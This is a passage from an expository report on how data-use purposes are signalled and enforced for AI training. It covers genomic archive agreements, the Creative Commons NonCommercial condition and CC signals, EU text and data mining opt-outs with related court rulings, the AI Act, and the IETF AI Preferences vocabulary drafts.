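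The agreement ties the data to one approved project for one year, with the option to renew. A researcher must submit a new request for any new use. This separates purposes in a way that a signal on a web page cannot. Similar contracts are common outside NIH. Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (*Toward ethical provenance tracking*, 2025) compared 29 agreements from research consortia around the world to develop a model agreement that archives can adopt.

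Committees review each request before releasing data, which gives them a chance to catch a mistaken or dishonest purpose. NIH also publishes the researcher's name and a description of the project, so outsiders can compare later publications with the approved purpose. Unlike many website administrators who used P3P, the people who assign the codes have reason to get them right, and GA4GH runs workshops to train them.

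Researchers must report a violation of the rules within 24 hours of discovering it and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH can respond by cutting off their access to all its controlled genomic datasets, which could end a geneticist's project.

Enforcement is weaker once the data leave the archive, because the institution holds a copy and NIH depends largely on researchers to report their own violations. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether the agreements are enforceable, and by whom, and doubts that temporarily losing access deters misuse. It adds that the main US federal rules on health privacy and research ethics give people no right to sue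 over a breach.

Some archives avoid releasing copies of the data. Researchers must analyse it on a system the archive controls, and may take away only their results. This makes use far easier to check, since the archive can record what they run. The approach helps less with generative models, because the result the researcher wants to take away is the model itself, whose parameters may hold some of the data.

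## Creative Commons: the NonCommercial condition and CC signals

Unlike genomic archives, authors who publish on the open web know few of the people who use their work. Many attach a Creative Commons licence, which gives everyone the same permissions in advance. Creative Commons, a US non-profit founded in 2001, issued its first licences in December 2002. One of their conditions, NonCommercial, allows or forbids a use according to its purpose. The public and the courts have had more than twenty years to interpret this condition, and AI developers now face the same question.

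### The three layers of a licence

Each licence has three layers. The legal code is the full text, which binds the parties. The deed is a summary in a few lines of plain language. The third layer is code that lets software recognise the licence, usually a link in the web page:

```
<a rel="license" href="https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by-nc/4.0/">CC BY-NC 4.0</a>
```

The attribute `rel="license"` marks a link to the page's licence, and the address identifies the licence and its version. Creative Commons also describes each licence in code as a set of permissions, requirements and prohibitions. The only prohibition in the licence above is named CommercialUse. Software can find that name, but nothing in the code helps it decide whether a particular use is commercial.

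The licences combine four conditions:

| Condition | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the author |
| ShareAlike (SA) | Publish adaptations under the same licence |
| NoDerivatives (ND) | Share only unaltered copies |
| NonCommercial (NC) | Use the work only for noncommercial purposes |

All six standard Creative Commons licences require Attribution, and five add one or two of the ShareAlike, NonCommercial and NoDerivatives conditions. Only NonCommercial depends on the purpose of the use. A translation of an article is an adaptation whatever the reason for making it, but whether printing that translation in a brochure is commercial depends on what the brochure is for.

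Early versions of the NonCommercial condition ruled out any use "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation". Version 4.0 keeps almost the same words but drops "private". The early versions also specified that swapping files without payment is not commercial. Creative Commons added this partly because a US court had found music swapping on Napster commercial even though no money changed hands. The condition was popular from the start, and *Defining "Noncommercial"* (Creative Commons, 2009) estimated that about two-thirds of the Creative Commons licences on the web included it.

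### What creators and users took it to mean

Creative Commons commissioned that study because people kept asking what the condition covered, most often whether a blog with advertisements could use NonCommercial material. Netpop Research, a market research firm, held interviews and focus groups, then surveyed 1,000 Americans who had created content such as photos, texts or music in the past year, and 1,005 who had used content online.

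The respondents came from a volunteer panel, which the firm matched to the US internet population by age and gender. Only 5% to 6% of those invited replied, so the results are a rough guide to US opinion in 2008 and 2009. The firm also ran open polls for people who follow Creative Commons, which 3,337 creators and 437 users answered. These people chose to take part, so their answers represent only their own views.

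Asked first to define commercial and noncommercial use in their own words, 73% of creators and 76% of users described a commercial use as one that makes money. Neither group had a majority definition of noncommercial use. The most common example, use by an individual, came from 19% of creators and 33% of users. More than 70% of those who gave a definition nonetheless believed that other people understood the difference as they did.

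Respondents then rated specific uses on a scale from 1 (definitely noncommercial) to 100 (definitely commercial). These are some of the average ratings:

| Use of the work | Creators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or private use by an individual | 24 | 16 |
| Course materials at a school that charges no tuition | 34 | 44 |
| A charitable purpose or social good | 34 | 45 |
| Use by a government body | 64 | 74 |
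| A website whose advertisements only cover hosting costs | 74 | 80 |
| An advertisement for another product | 89 | 87 |
| Any use that makes the user money | 92 | 89 |

Creators and users largely agreed about uses that make money but differed on those in the middle of the scale. Users generally rated a use as more commercial than creators did, except for private use. Creators who earned money from their work were more lenient about most uses than those who did not. Creative Commons suggested that this helps explain why it knew of few disputes, since the people with most reason to complain tended to be more tolerant.

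Ratings depended on context. The table shows the average ratings for use by a government body when respondents rated it among other uses by organisations. When the same use appeared among charitable purposes, the averages fell to 58 for creators and 62 for users. Ratings also rose if a non-profit organisation used a work for a purpose its creator found objectionable, by about 10 points among creators and 15 among users compared with charitable use in general, even though the description mentioned no money.

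Late in the survey, Netpop showed respondents the wording of the condition without naming its source. Among creators, 87% called it the same as their own definition or compatible with it, as did 85% of users. This agreement is weak evidence that the term is definable, because people seem to have read their own definitions into the wording. The wording does not mention advertising, yet about 60% of US respondents considered any use on an advertising-supported website definitely commercial, compared with only about 30% in the open polls. Most users who rejected the wording objected to "primarily" because they thought any payment made a use commercial.

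In the open polls, about half the creators who had used the NonCommercial condition had been asked whether a use was acceptable, although a public licence is supposed to spare people from having to ask permission. Focus group participants from the technology industry said that large companies avoided NonCommercial material altogether. The condition therefore discouraged some uses that creators would have allowed.

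Creative Commons decided to be cautious about changing the wording, because a clearer definition would break the expectations of people who had relied on the old one. It also argued against offering several kinds of NonCommercial licence, such as one that allows advertising, because survey respondents agreed less about advertising once the questions introduced details, including cost recovery.

### Deutschlandradio's photograph

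In 2012 the German public broadcaster Deutschlandradio illustrated an article on its website with a photograph of a demonstration. The photographer had offered it on Flickr under the BY-NC 2.0 licence, and sued, arguing that the broadcaster's use was commercial.

In March 2014, a Cologne court interpreted the NonCommercial condition as allowing only private use. *Cologne District Court equates non-commercial use with private use* (Raab, 2014) reports that this was the court's first ruling on the condition. The court relied on a rule of German copyright law under which authors, in case of doubt, keep any rights that the purpose of a contract does not require them to give up. Under the court's interpretation, even a charity could not have put the photograph in the case on its website.

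Deutschlandradio appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne (OLG Köln). In its *Urteil vom 31.10.2014* (2014), the court held that the particular use matters, not the kind of organisation behind it, so a public body's uses are not automatically noncommercial. The website was also not strictly free, because German households pay a broadcasting fee in return for the service.

The judges then looked for an answer in the licence text, a Creative Commons brochure, the likely motives of photographers and the 2009 study, but found no clear one. The brochure stressed that the type of user does not matter, but also called any use on a private company's website clearly commercial, even if visitors pay nothing. In the study, people considered government use fairly commercial, and private use was their most common example of noncommercial use.

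Under German law, doubts about the meaning of standard terms count against the party who introduced them. The judges applied this rule to the photographer, although Creative Commons had written the text. Since the licence could reasonably mean that a public broadcaster may use a picture when it gains no direct financial advantage, they adopted that meaning.

Deutschlandradio still lost, because it had cropped the photographer's name out of the corner of the picture and had not stated that the picture was an excerpt. It had printed the name below the picture, but the judges noted that someone who found the image through a search engine might not see it there. The licence ends automatically when a user breaks its terms, so the broadcaster had no permission to use the photograph. The court banned further use and awarded €482.13 in legal costs, but not the €310 in damages that the photographer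 sought. Although the photographer had sued over the purpose of the use, the case was decided on attribution, which the judges could check by comparing the two pictures.

The rule on unclear terms could also affect AI signals. If a German court treated a signal as a standard contract term, a publisher who chose a vaguely defined purpose would bear the risk of that vagueness, even if someone else wrote the vocabulary.

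### Great Minds and the copy shop

Great Minds, a US non-profit, sells a mathematics curriculum as books and also offers it online under a BY-NC-SA licence. School districts paid FedEx Office shops in Michigan and New York to copy it for their classrooms. Great Minds demanded royalties from FedEx, which profited from the copying.

By the time the case reached a federal appeals court, FedEx accepted that its service was commercial and that it would have broken the licence if it had been using the material in its own right. Great Minds did not claim that the schools' use was commercial. The parties still disagreed about whether the schools' purpose or FedEx's counted.

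In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for FedEx. The court relied on agency law, under which a person acting on someone else's behalf generally exercises the other person's rights. A teacher who photocopies a worksheet does so for the school district and needs no separate licence. The judges saw no reason to treat a district differently because it hired a shop to make the same copies. A licensor who wants to exclude contractors must say so in the licence.

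The judges also pointed out that FedEx sold a copying service, not ready-made copies of the curriculum. A shop that printed a stock of the books and sold them to schools would presumably be acting for its own purpose. In *Recent U.S. Legal Decision Reinforces Strength of CC Licenses* (2018), Creative Commons welcomed the ruling, although the court had refused to admit the organization's written argument.

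Both courts looked at the use rather than the type of user, which makes NonCommercial closer to the genomic code NCU (not-for-profit use) than to NPU (not-for-profit organisations). Neither case involved AI, but the American court's reasoning extends to it fairly naturally. A university that pays a cloud company to train a research model on NonCommercial texts is in much the same position as the school districts. If the cloud company keeps the texts and trains its own products on them, it is pursuing its own purpose and would need its own permission.

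### What the licences control in AI training

Users can ignore a licence's conditions if copyright law already allows their use, for example because a US court considers it fair use. Creative Commons licences state that they do not limit fair use. European law has its own exceptions for automated analysis.

Courts disagree on whether AI training needs permission. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for Creative Commons, lists a US ruling that Anthropic's training was fair use, another that training by Ross, a legal research company, was not, and an Indian ruling in favour of OpenAI. The same NonCommercial photograph may therefore be usable for AI training without permission in one case but not in another.

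In 2019 IBM researchers used more than a million Flickr photos with Creative Commons licences for AI research. ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, gives this as an example of how companies that rely on fair use could disregard a NonCommercial condition.

Creative Commons concludes in its guidance on AI training that a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent training, and may instead stop people from doing things the author would welcome, such as translating the work. Hollich repeats the advice to choose the most permissive licence that meets one's goals. Some publishers instead favour stricter licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large scholarly publisher, now recommends BY-NC-ND, the most restrictive of the six licences.

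Where copyright does require permission, the licence conditions apply, and Creative Commons has described how developers could meet them. For Attribution, a developer could link to the source of the training dataset. A system that retrieves documents should ideally credit the particular work behind an answer. Under ShareAlike, a developer who publishes a model based on the licensed material would have to release the model under the same licence. The developer cannot do this if the training data include both BY-SA and BY-NC-SA works, because the model cannot carry both licences. A company that trains a model to sell it would presumably breach the NonCommercial condition.

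Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, accused Creative Commons of avoiding the issue. He wrote that it was "dancing on a very fine line" by suggesting that training does not infringe copyright while also insisting that training should benefit the public. He suspected that it wanted to endorse training on open content. Creative Commons has since acknowledged that many people take its licences as permission to train, and that this follows from how broad the licences are.

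### Why there is no "no AI" condition

Creative Commons considered adding AI terms to the licences but chose to develop separate tools, for reasons it gives in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026). The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and they expressly do not let authors restrict uses beyond those rights. A "no AI" condition that stayed within copyright would have no effect wherever the law already permits training, and a broader condition would change what the licences are.

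Someone who sees a Creative Commons licence should also be able to trust that its standard terms are the only ones. The organisation's trademark policy therefore does not allow people to call a work CC-licensed if they have added restrictions of their own.

People who use the licences also disagree about AI. Some see any attempt to control uses outside copyright as a betrayal of open sharing, and others see it as essential. Creative Commons thought these positions might be irreconcilable, and tools separate from the licences let it experiment without forcing either side to accept a changed licence.

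A new condition would do little for works that people have already shared. Under the licence in the Deutschlandradio case, a photographer can stop distributing a picture but cannot withdraw permission from those who follow the terms. Authors have put tens of billions of works under Creative Commons licences, many before AI training was a common concern. Anna Tumadóttir, chief executive of Creative Commons, asks in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) whether the intentions behind that earlier sharing still hold.

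### CC signals

In July 2024 Tumadóttir, in a passage that BCcampus quotes in a textbook on open scholarship, suggested giving creators a way to tell AI developers "no, unless…". A year later, in June 2025, Creative Commons published a draft of CC signals. It has four elements, whose wording The Conversation's *Creative Commons Signals for AI usage of human content* reproduces:

| Element | What the AI developer should do |
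|---|---|
| Credit | Give appropriate credit, depending on the method, means and context of use |
| Direct Contribution | Support the declaring party with money or in kind, for developing and maintaining the material |
| Ecosystem Contribution | Support the wider ecosystem it benefits from, with money or in kind |
| Open | Use the material only in an open AI system |

Every signal includes Credit, either alone or with one of the other elements, so there are four signals. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the draft expected developers to cite the training dataset at a minimum, and expected chatbots to cite and link to the material they refer to in an answer.

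The declaring party also selects the category of machine use that a signal applies to. Creative Commons borrowed these categories from a vocabulary that the IETF is developing. A museum that selects AI training and the signal Credit + Open tells developers that they may train on its collection if they credit it and their system is open. If the museum wants to refuse training altogether, it can do so with the IETF vocabulary and doesn't need a signal. Creative Commons' *CC signals* explains that the signals are for people who want to allow reuse "but with terms attached".

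Creative Commons says the elements are meant to reflect reciprocity, not to limit the types of AI training. The reasoning is that allowing AI use unconditionally gives the museum nothing towards the cost of keeping its collection online, while refusing it withdraws the collection from uses that benefit the public. If enough institutions refuse, the public loses access along with the AI companies. Creative Commons says this is already happening, as publishers put up paywalls and block bots in ways that also keep out researchers and web archives.

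The elements are harder to define than a yes or a no. Both kinds of contribution depend on a "good faith valuation" that takes account of the developer's use and financial means. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a training run and values each text by its share of the training data. A newspaper article that makes up one part in 16 billion would be worth 1.25 cents, and an archive of 100,000 such articles would be worth $1,250. Another developer, also acting in good faith, could start from its annual revenue and arrive at a far larger sum.

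The draft also directs payment to the declaring party, who need not be the author. The signals are for "dataset holders", according to the launch announcement (reposted in The Living Library's *Introducing CC Signals*). If the museum's collection includes a living photographer's work, a direct contribution would support the collection's upkeep, and the photographer might receive nothing.

### From preferences to enforceable terms

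During its consultation, Creative Commons consistently heard that preferences without enforcement do not change the balance of power between creators and AI companies. People also objected that a signal cannot give them agency in a system they never chose to join. A developer that ignored the draft signals would not have broken any promise, and nobody outside the company could see whether it had calculated a contribution.

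Creative Commons accepted much of this criticism. *CC Signals What We've Been Working On* (December 2025) describes plans to test ways of making signals legally enforceable and to find out which of their elements change developers' behaviour. Creative Commons was also working with the group behind Really Simple Licensing, a standard for machine-readable licensing terms, so that developers could pay a community as well as individual rights holders.

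Creative Commons had expanded its plan by May 2026. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) made attribution a requirement, where the draft had treated it as a preference. AI developers often say that language models cannot credit their sources, and Creative Commons replied that this results from design choices rather than technical necessity. The reply is convincing for retrieval, where the system can track which documents it passed to the model. It is less convincing for training, because even a complete list of the training documents would not show which of them influenced a particular sentence. Creative Commons plans to start with retrieval and show how credit can work there.

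The plan also covers opt-outs from AI use, which Creative Commons supports if they are narrow enough to allow research, education and preservation by libraries and museums. It has proposed additions to the IETF vocabulary for this purpose.

The largest change is a planned legal tool for people and institutions that look after openly shared collections, such as archives and data repositories. They could set conditions for access to a whole collection, with stricter ones for companies whose bulk downloads put a heavy load on its servers. This looks more like the agreements that genomic archives use than like a public licence. Creative Commons acknowledges that going beyond copyright is a major shift. If the tool works through contracts, it will not bind a company that gets the same works from another site without accepting the terms.

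Creative Commons held another meeting on the project in November 2026. Harris (2026), in *Advancing CC Signals*, reported that the organization was preparing for public alpha testing in 2027. A year and a half after the launch, there is therefore no evidence yet of how AI companies respond to the revised scheme.

The new tool would exempt public-interest uses from all its conditions, so Creative Commons will again need a purpose term that institutions and AI companies interpret the same way. In the 2009 survey, respondents agreed least about uses for charity or the public good. Even when a non-profit organisation made the charitable use, only 13% of creators and 23% of users considered it definitely noncommercial.

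## The European opt-out from text and data mining

A Creative Commons condition applies only where the law requires a developer to get permission. EU copyright law grants permission in advance for one purpose, text and data mining (TDM), but usually lets the rights holder withdraw it. The rule comes from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which each member state has written into its own law.

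### One definition and two exceptions

Article 2(2) of the directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Counting how often newspapers mention inflation is TDM, and so is searching medical papers for links between a gene and a disease. Mining usually involves copying, which normally needs the rights holder's permission, so the directive makes two exceptions.

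Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders cannot opt out of this exception, even by contract.

Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for TDM, including for profit, and keep the copies as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply where the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For online content, the reservation must be made by machine-readable means. *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a discussion of opt-outs published in a US copyright journal, notes that the EU is still debating what "expressly", "rightholders", "appropriate" and "machine-readable" mean. Recital 18, part of the directive's preamble, counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means.

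The effect of a reservation therefore depends on who is mining and why. Suppose a newspaper has validly reserved TDM for all its articles:

| Who copies the articles | Purpose | Does the reservation apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A university | Studying how the press covers elections | No |
| A research institute that a company controls, if the company also gets preferential access to the results | The same study | Yes, because the institute loses the research exception |
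| A company's research department | A scientific paper | Yes, because Article 3 does not cover companies |
| A non-profit | A free dataset for AI researchers | No, according to two courts in Hamburg |
| An AI company | Training a commercial model | Yes, if training counts as TDM |

All five may send similar crawlers, so the newspaper's server log will often not show which of them it is dealing with.

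### A photograph in Hamburg

The non-profit in the table resembles LAION, a German association that built LAION-5B, a dataset developers use to train image generators. The dataset lists links to 5.85 billion online images with a description of each. To build it, LAION downloaded images from an existing list of links and used software to discard the images that did not match their descriptions.

One of the images LAION downloaded was a watermarked preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms forbade visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose. Kneschke sued LAION over the copy.

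The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION in September 2024. The court classed the download as TDM because LAION's software looked for a correlation by checking whether images matched their descriptions. It did not decide whether training a model is also TDM. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) includes a translation of the judgment.

Kneschke argued that the dataset would help AI companies produce competing pictures. The court answered that building a dataset, training a model on it and using the model are separate steps, and that nobody can foresee what the model will produce when the dataset is being built. Data protection regulators take nearly the opposite position, expecting developers to state a model's foreseeable capabilities before they collect the data.

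The court decided the case on the research exception. It reasoned that preparing a dataset can be research if its purpose is to gain knowledge later, and that LAION published the dataset free of charge. The exception applied even though companies also trained on the dataset. The ruling gives those companies limited help, because LAION-5B contains links to images rather than the images themselves. A company that trains on the images must download them itself, and would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any reservations.

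#### Is a sentence machine-readable?

The regional court also considered the agency's terms, although it did not need to. It was inclined to think that software can read a reservation written in ordinary language, depending on the technology available when the copying takes place. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, developers are expected to find reservations with state-of-the-art technology, which in the court's view includes programs that understand text. The court also thought it contradictory to let developers use the exception to build models that understand text without requiring them to use such models to read a refusal.

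Some lawyers object that this is circular, because software that reads the terms is itself mining text. The court replied that copyright restricts copying, not analysis, and that a crawler could check the terms using only a temporary copy, which another exception allows.

Kneschke lost again on 10 December 2025, when Hamburg's higher regional court held that LAION could rely on both the research exception and the general one (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, press release, 2025). Because Kneschke sold his pictures through the agency, its reservation counted as his own, but it was not machine-readable.

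Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that, under the appeal court's test, software must be able to interpret the text as well as capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. The court applied this test to the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The terms did not mention TDM, so a program would have had to work out that a ban on bots covered it.

Both courts judged machine-readability by the technology available in 2021, but they disagreed about what it could do. The regional court reasoned that because LAION's software could process image descriptions, it might also have been able to read the terms. This is weak evidence, because checking whether a caption fits a picture is much easier than interpreting a legal clause.

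Paul Keller, who wrote the Open Future analysis and co-edits the IETF vocabulary, doubts that a court would reach the same result for a copy made in 2025. The same sentence on a website may therefore have had no effect in 2021 but be binding now.

The appeal court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported in September that the federal court was poised to refer questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception to the EU's Court of Justice.

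### Named bots and ordinary web pages

A reservation in robots.txt is easy for software to read but can be too narrow. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, a case between Dutch news publishers and a news-monitoring company. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked several AI crawlers by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The court did not accept this as a reservation against HowardsHome, which the files did not name. Open Future reports that the court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, but did not require a particular technical standard.

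A publisher that lists companies one by one is protected only against those it lists. It could instead use the asterisk wildcard in robots.txt to ban every crawler, but that would also ban search engines unless it made exceptions for them.

In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court took a view more favorable to publishers. It accepted a clear policy on an ordinary web page as a reservation, without requiring a robots.txt entry, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup*. Neither case concerned AI training. Until the EU's highest court settles the question, the same policy page could be a valid reservation in Denmark but not in the Netherlands.

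### Training, memorized text and AI answers

Some German legal scholars argue that TDM extracts information hidden in data, whereas generative training uses the creative content itself, so the exceptions do not cover it. The Hamburg Regional Court doubted that anyone can separate the two in a digitised work. It also noted that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover their training.

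#### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled on a claim by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics. The court held that the model was a copy because its parameters contained the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes how the court distinguished between assembling the training data, training the model and using it. The TDM exception covers copies made to assemble the data, but not text that stays in the trained model, because that text no longer serves any analysis.

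The court also held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that appeared in ChatGPT's answers. A user who provokes an output can become responsible for it instead, but the prompts in this case were simple. The case has gone to appeal.

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's expression. Both views may be right about different texts. Many websites repeat the words of a popular song, and Banaei and colleagues found that repeated texts leave a much clearer trace than texts inserted once. The Munich ruling therefore helps songwriters more than it helps a newspaper whose article appeared only once in the training data and cannot be recited by the model.

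#### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over both the training of Gemini and its answers, in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. One of Like Company's sites had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, and the summary gave the dimensions of a special pool and described public criticism, neither of which was in the article.

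Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He still answers them, finding that the TDM exception generally covers the training of large language models.

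According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers must have lawful access, which rules out using pirate sites and getting around technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to make such a reservation. Terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, which is close to what the Hamburg Regional Court said.

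For AI answers, Szpunar turns to a different rule, Article 15 of the directive, which gives press publishers rights over the online use of their publications. It protects how an article is written but not the facts it reports. A chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the right in two situations:

- It got to the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
- Its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original.

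The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if the company has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Szpunar did not think the dolphin summary met the test. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open implicitly agree to this use.

If the court follows the opinion, a TDM reservation would matter for training but much less for AI answers. Even without a reservation, a newspaper could stop Gemini from retelling an article almost word for word, but it could not stop Gemini from reporting the article's facts if Google had accessed the page lawfully.

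### What the AI Act adds

Under copyright law, the rights holder has to discover a violation and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the EU Copyright Directive. According to W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, this requirement should apply wherever the company trains its model. That matters because many large developers train outside the EU, where EU copyright law may not apply to the copying.

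The European Commission enforces this duty and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A newspaper cannot bring such a case itself. The duty concerns the company's policy, so one reserved article in a training set might not prove a breach.

Companies must also publish a summary of their training data. Szpunar referred to this summary when the question arose of how rights holders can check whether developers respect their reservations. The summary can show that a company collected a lot of text from a publisher's site. But under the Commission's template, companies list heavily scraped domains, not individual pages, so the summary would not reveal a copy of an article that reached the training data through a small partner site.

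#### The Code of Practice and the missing list

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter covers rights reservations. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry group's blog, companies that sign the code commit to follow robots.txt, protocols that standards organisations have adopted, and other widely used protocols that are "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level.

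No list of generally agreed protocols existed, so the Commission began to compile one. It asked for views on the methods identified in a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office and accepted responses until 23 January 2026. According to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission planned to hold workshops, publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years. After the consultation closed, the law firm CMS reported that the Commission would next seek agreement among the different groups. Szpunar's November opinion still describes common standards as forthcoming.

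Until the list is published, robots.txt is the only method specified in the code. A publisher who uses another method must show that a standards organisation has adopted it, or rely on a court to find it machine-readable.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

One candidate for the list was written specifically for Article 4. A community group at the W3C, the body that also produced P3P, developed the TDM Reservation Protocol, which is not a formal web standard. A newspaper's server could send it in the HTTP headers with each article:

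```
tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: https://newspaper.example/policies/tdm.json
```

In the first line, 1 means that the rights holder reserves TDM rights, and 0 means that it does not. The optional second line links to a policy in which the newspaper can give a contact and its licensing terms. The newspaper can also put this information in a web page's code or in one file that covers the whole site.

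If an AI company's crawler fetches the article and finds a 1, Article 4 does not permit the company to use the article for commercial training, but the company can follow the link and ask for a licence. A university that finds the same 1 can still mine the article for research. The protocol doesn't need separate codes for the two, because the directive determines whom the reservation binds.

Software can act on the first line without interpreting any prose, which meets the Hamburg appeal court's test as long as crawlers look for it. The protocol is much less useful to a publisher who wants to allow one kind of mining and refuse another. With the 1, a publisher refuses every kind of mining that the law lets it refuse, and any finer distinction has to go into the linked policy, which a crawler might not read. Open Future lists several other schemes with opt-outs, including C2PA and IPTC PLUS,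 and notes that these two use their own vocabularies.

### What a broad refusal costs

Keller argues that TDM has an advantage over other purposes because EU law defines it, while many narrower terms have no agreed meaning. A publisher who reserves TDM doesn't have to predict what developers will do next. A company can't escape the reservation by calling its training "product development", because the definition depends on the analysis, not the product. The IETF group's early drafts also had a "text and data mining" category.

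The dispute over memorized lyrics shows that the definition of TDM is hard to apply in borderline cases, but its breadth is a greater problem for a newspaper. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as TDM. On that reading, a search engine that copies articles for its index relies on the same exception as an AI company that copies them for training. A newspaper that reserves all TDM would also withdraw permission from the search engines that bring it readers.

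In practice, the newspaper would be unlikely to sue a search engine for listing it, and could argue that allowing the engine's crawler in robots.txt gives permission. But if the same company also trains models, it could claim that this permission covers training too. The newspaper would have to say which use it permitted, and it cannot do that with a single broad purpose.

Blocking the crawler altogether is clearer but may harm the publisher more. Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. He still concludes that publishers are in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds these two points hard to reconcile. A publisher that blocks Google risks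 losing most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. This criticism is convincing for a newspaper whose stories also appear elsewhere. A publisher with exclusive reporting is in a stronger position, though Szpunar's view that facts are free to use reduces that advantage.

European law seems to let a publisher refuse only some kinds of TDM. Google-Extended covers certain uses by one company, and Szpunar accepts it as a reservation. The Hamburg Regional Court likewise asked whether a reservation clearly covers a particular use, not every use. A newspaper could therefore refuse only training, and search engines could keep indexing its articles under the exception.

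The directive does not define training, so crawler operators cannot look up in the law whether "no training" covers a search engine's ranking model or the fine-tuning of a chatbot.

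## The IETF vocabulary: training, AI use and search

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been writing shared definitions for crawler operators since January 2025. The charter in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* covers preferences about AI model "development, deployment, and use". Keller, of the European think tank Open Future, and Thomson, of Mozilla, edit the vocabulary. The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, decide when the group has reached rough consensus, which requires broad support and an answer to each serious objection, but not unanimity.

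The group has not reached consensus on any category, and the list has changed repeatedly:

| Version | Categories |
|---|---|
| Draft 02, July 2025 | Automated Processing, which contained AI Training (with Generative AI Training inside it), AI Use and Search |
| Draft 03, September 2025 | The same, without AI Use |
| Zürich proposal, October 2025 | Foundation Model Production, AI Output, Search |
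| Draft 05, December 2025 | Foundation Model Production, Search |
| Draft 07, August 2026 | AI Model Training, Search |
| Draft 08, September 2026 | AI Training, AI Use, Search |

Draft 08 followed a meeting at the end of August and was still the current version on 28 November 2026, after the group's October meeting and the IETF's full meeting in November. In early November, Cooper reported that the group was still discussing the wording for training, had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, and remained divided over AI use.

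### Categories inside categories

In April 2025 the group adopted a proposal by Keller's organisation as its starting point, according to Open Future's *IETF working group will further develop our proposal for an opt-out vocabulary* (2025). The outermost category, text and data mining, was defined almost as in the EU directive and contained all the others. An answer for this category applied to everything inside it, unless the declaring party gave a different answer for an inner category. A newspaper could therefore refuse mining but allow search, and its refusal would also cover uses not yet invented.

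In July 2025 a smaller design team met in London. According to the IETF's *AIPref Design Team Meeting Notes* (2025), some members disliked the name "text and data mining" because it tied an international vocabulary to a European legal term whose meaning was still unsettled. The editors renamed the category Automated Processing and kept the definition.

The team also discussed why there should be two training categories. With both, a hospital's publisher could allow the training of a model that classifies scans but refuse the training of one that generates text. One member asked whether the broader category would be empty, since most large models can generate content. Others replied that it would include specialised models, such as those for medicine.

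The AI Use category caused more disagreement. In draft 02 it covered any use of content as input to a trained model. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes two positions that the London meeting could not reconcile. Some participants wanted the category because publishers expect their future business to depend on controlling such uses. Others thought it would let websites control almost any interaction with their content that involved some AI, including uses that copyright law permits. On 8 August the chairs told the editors to remove the category because they saw no path to consensus.

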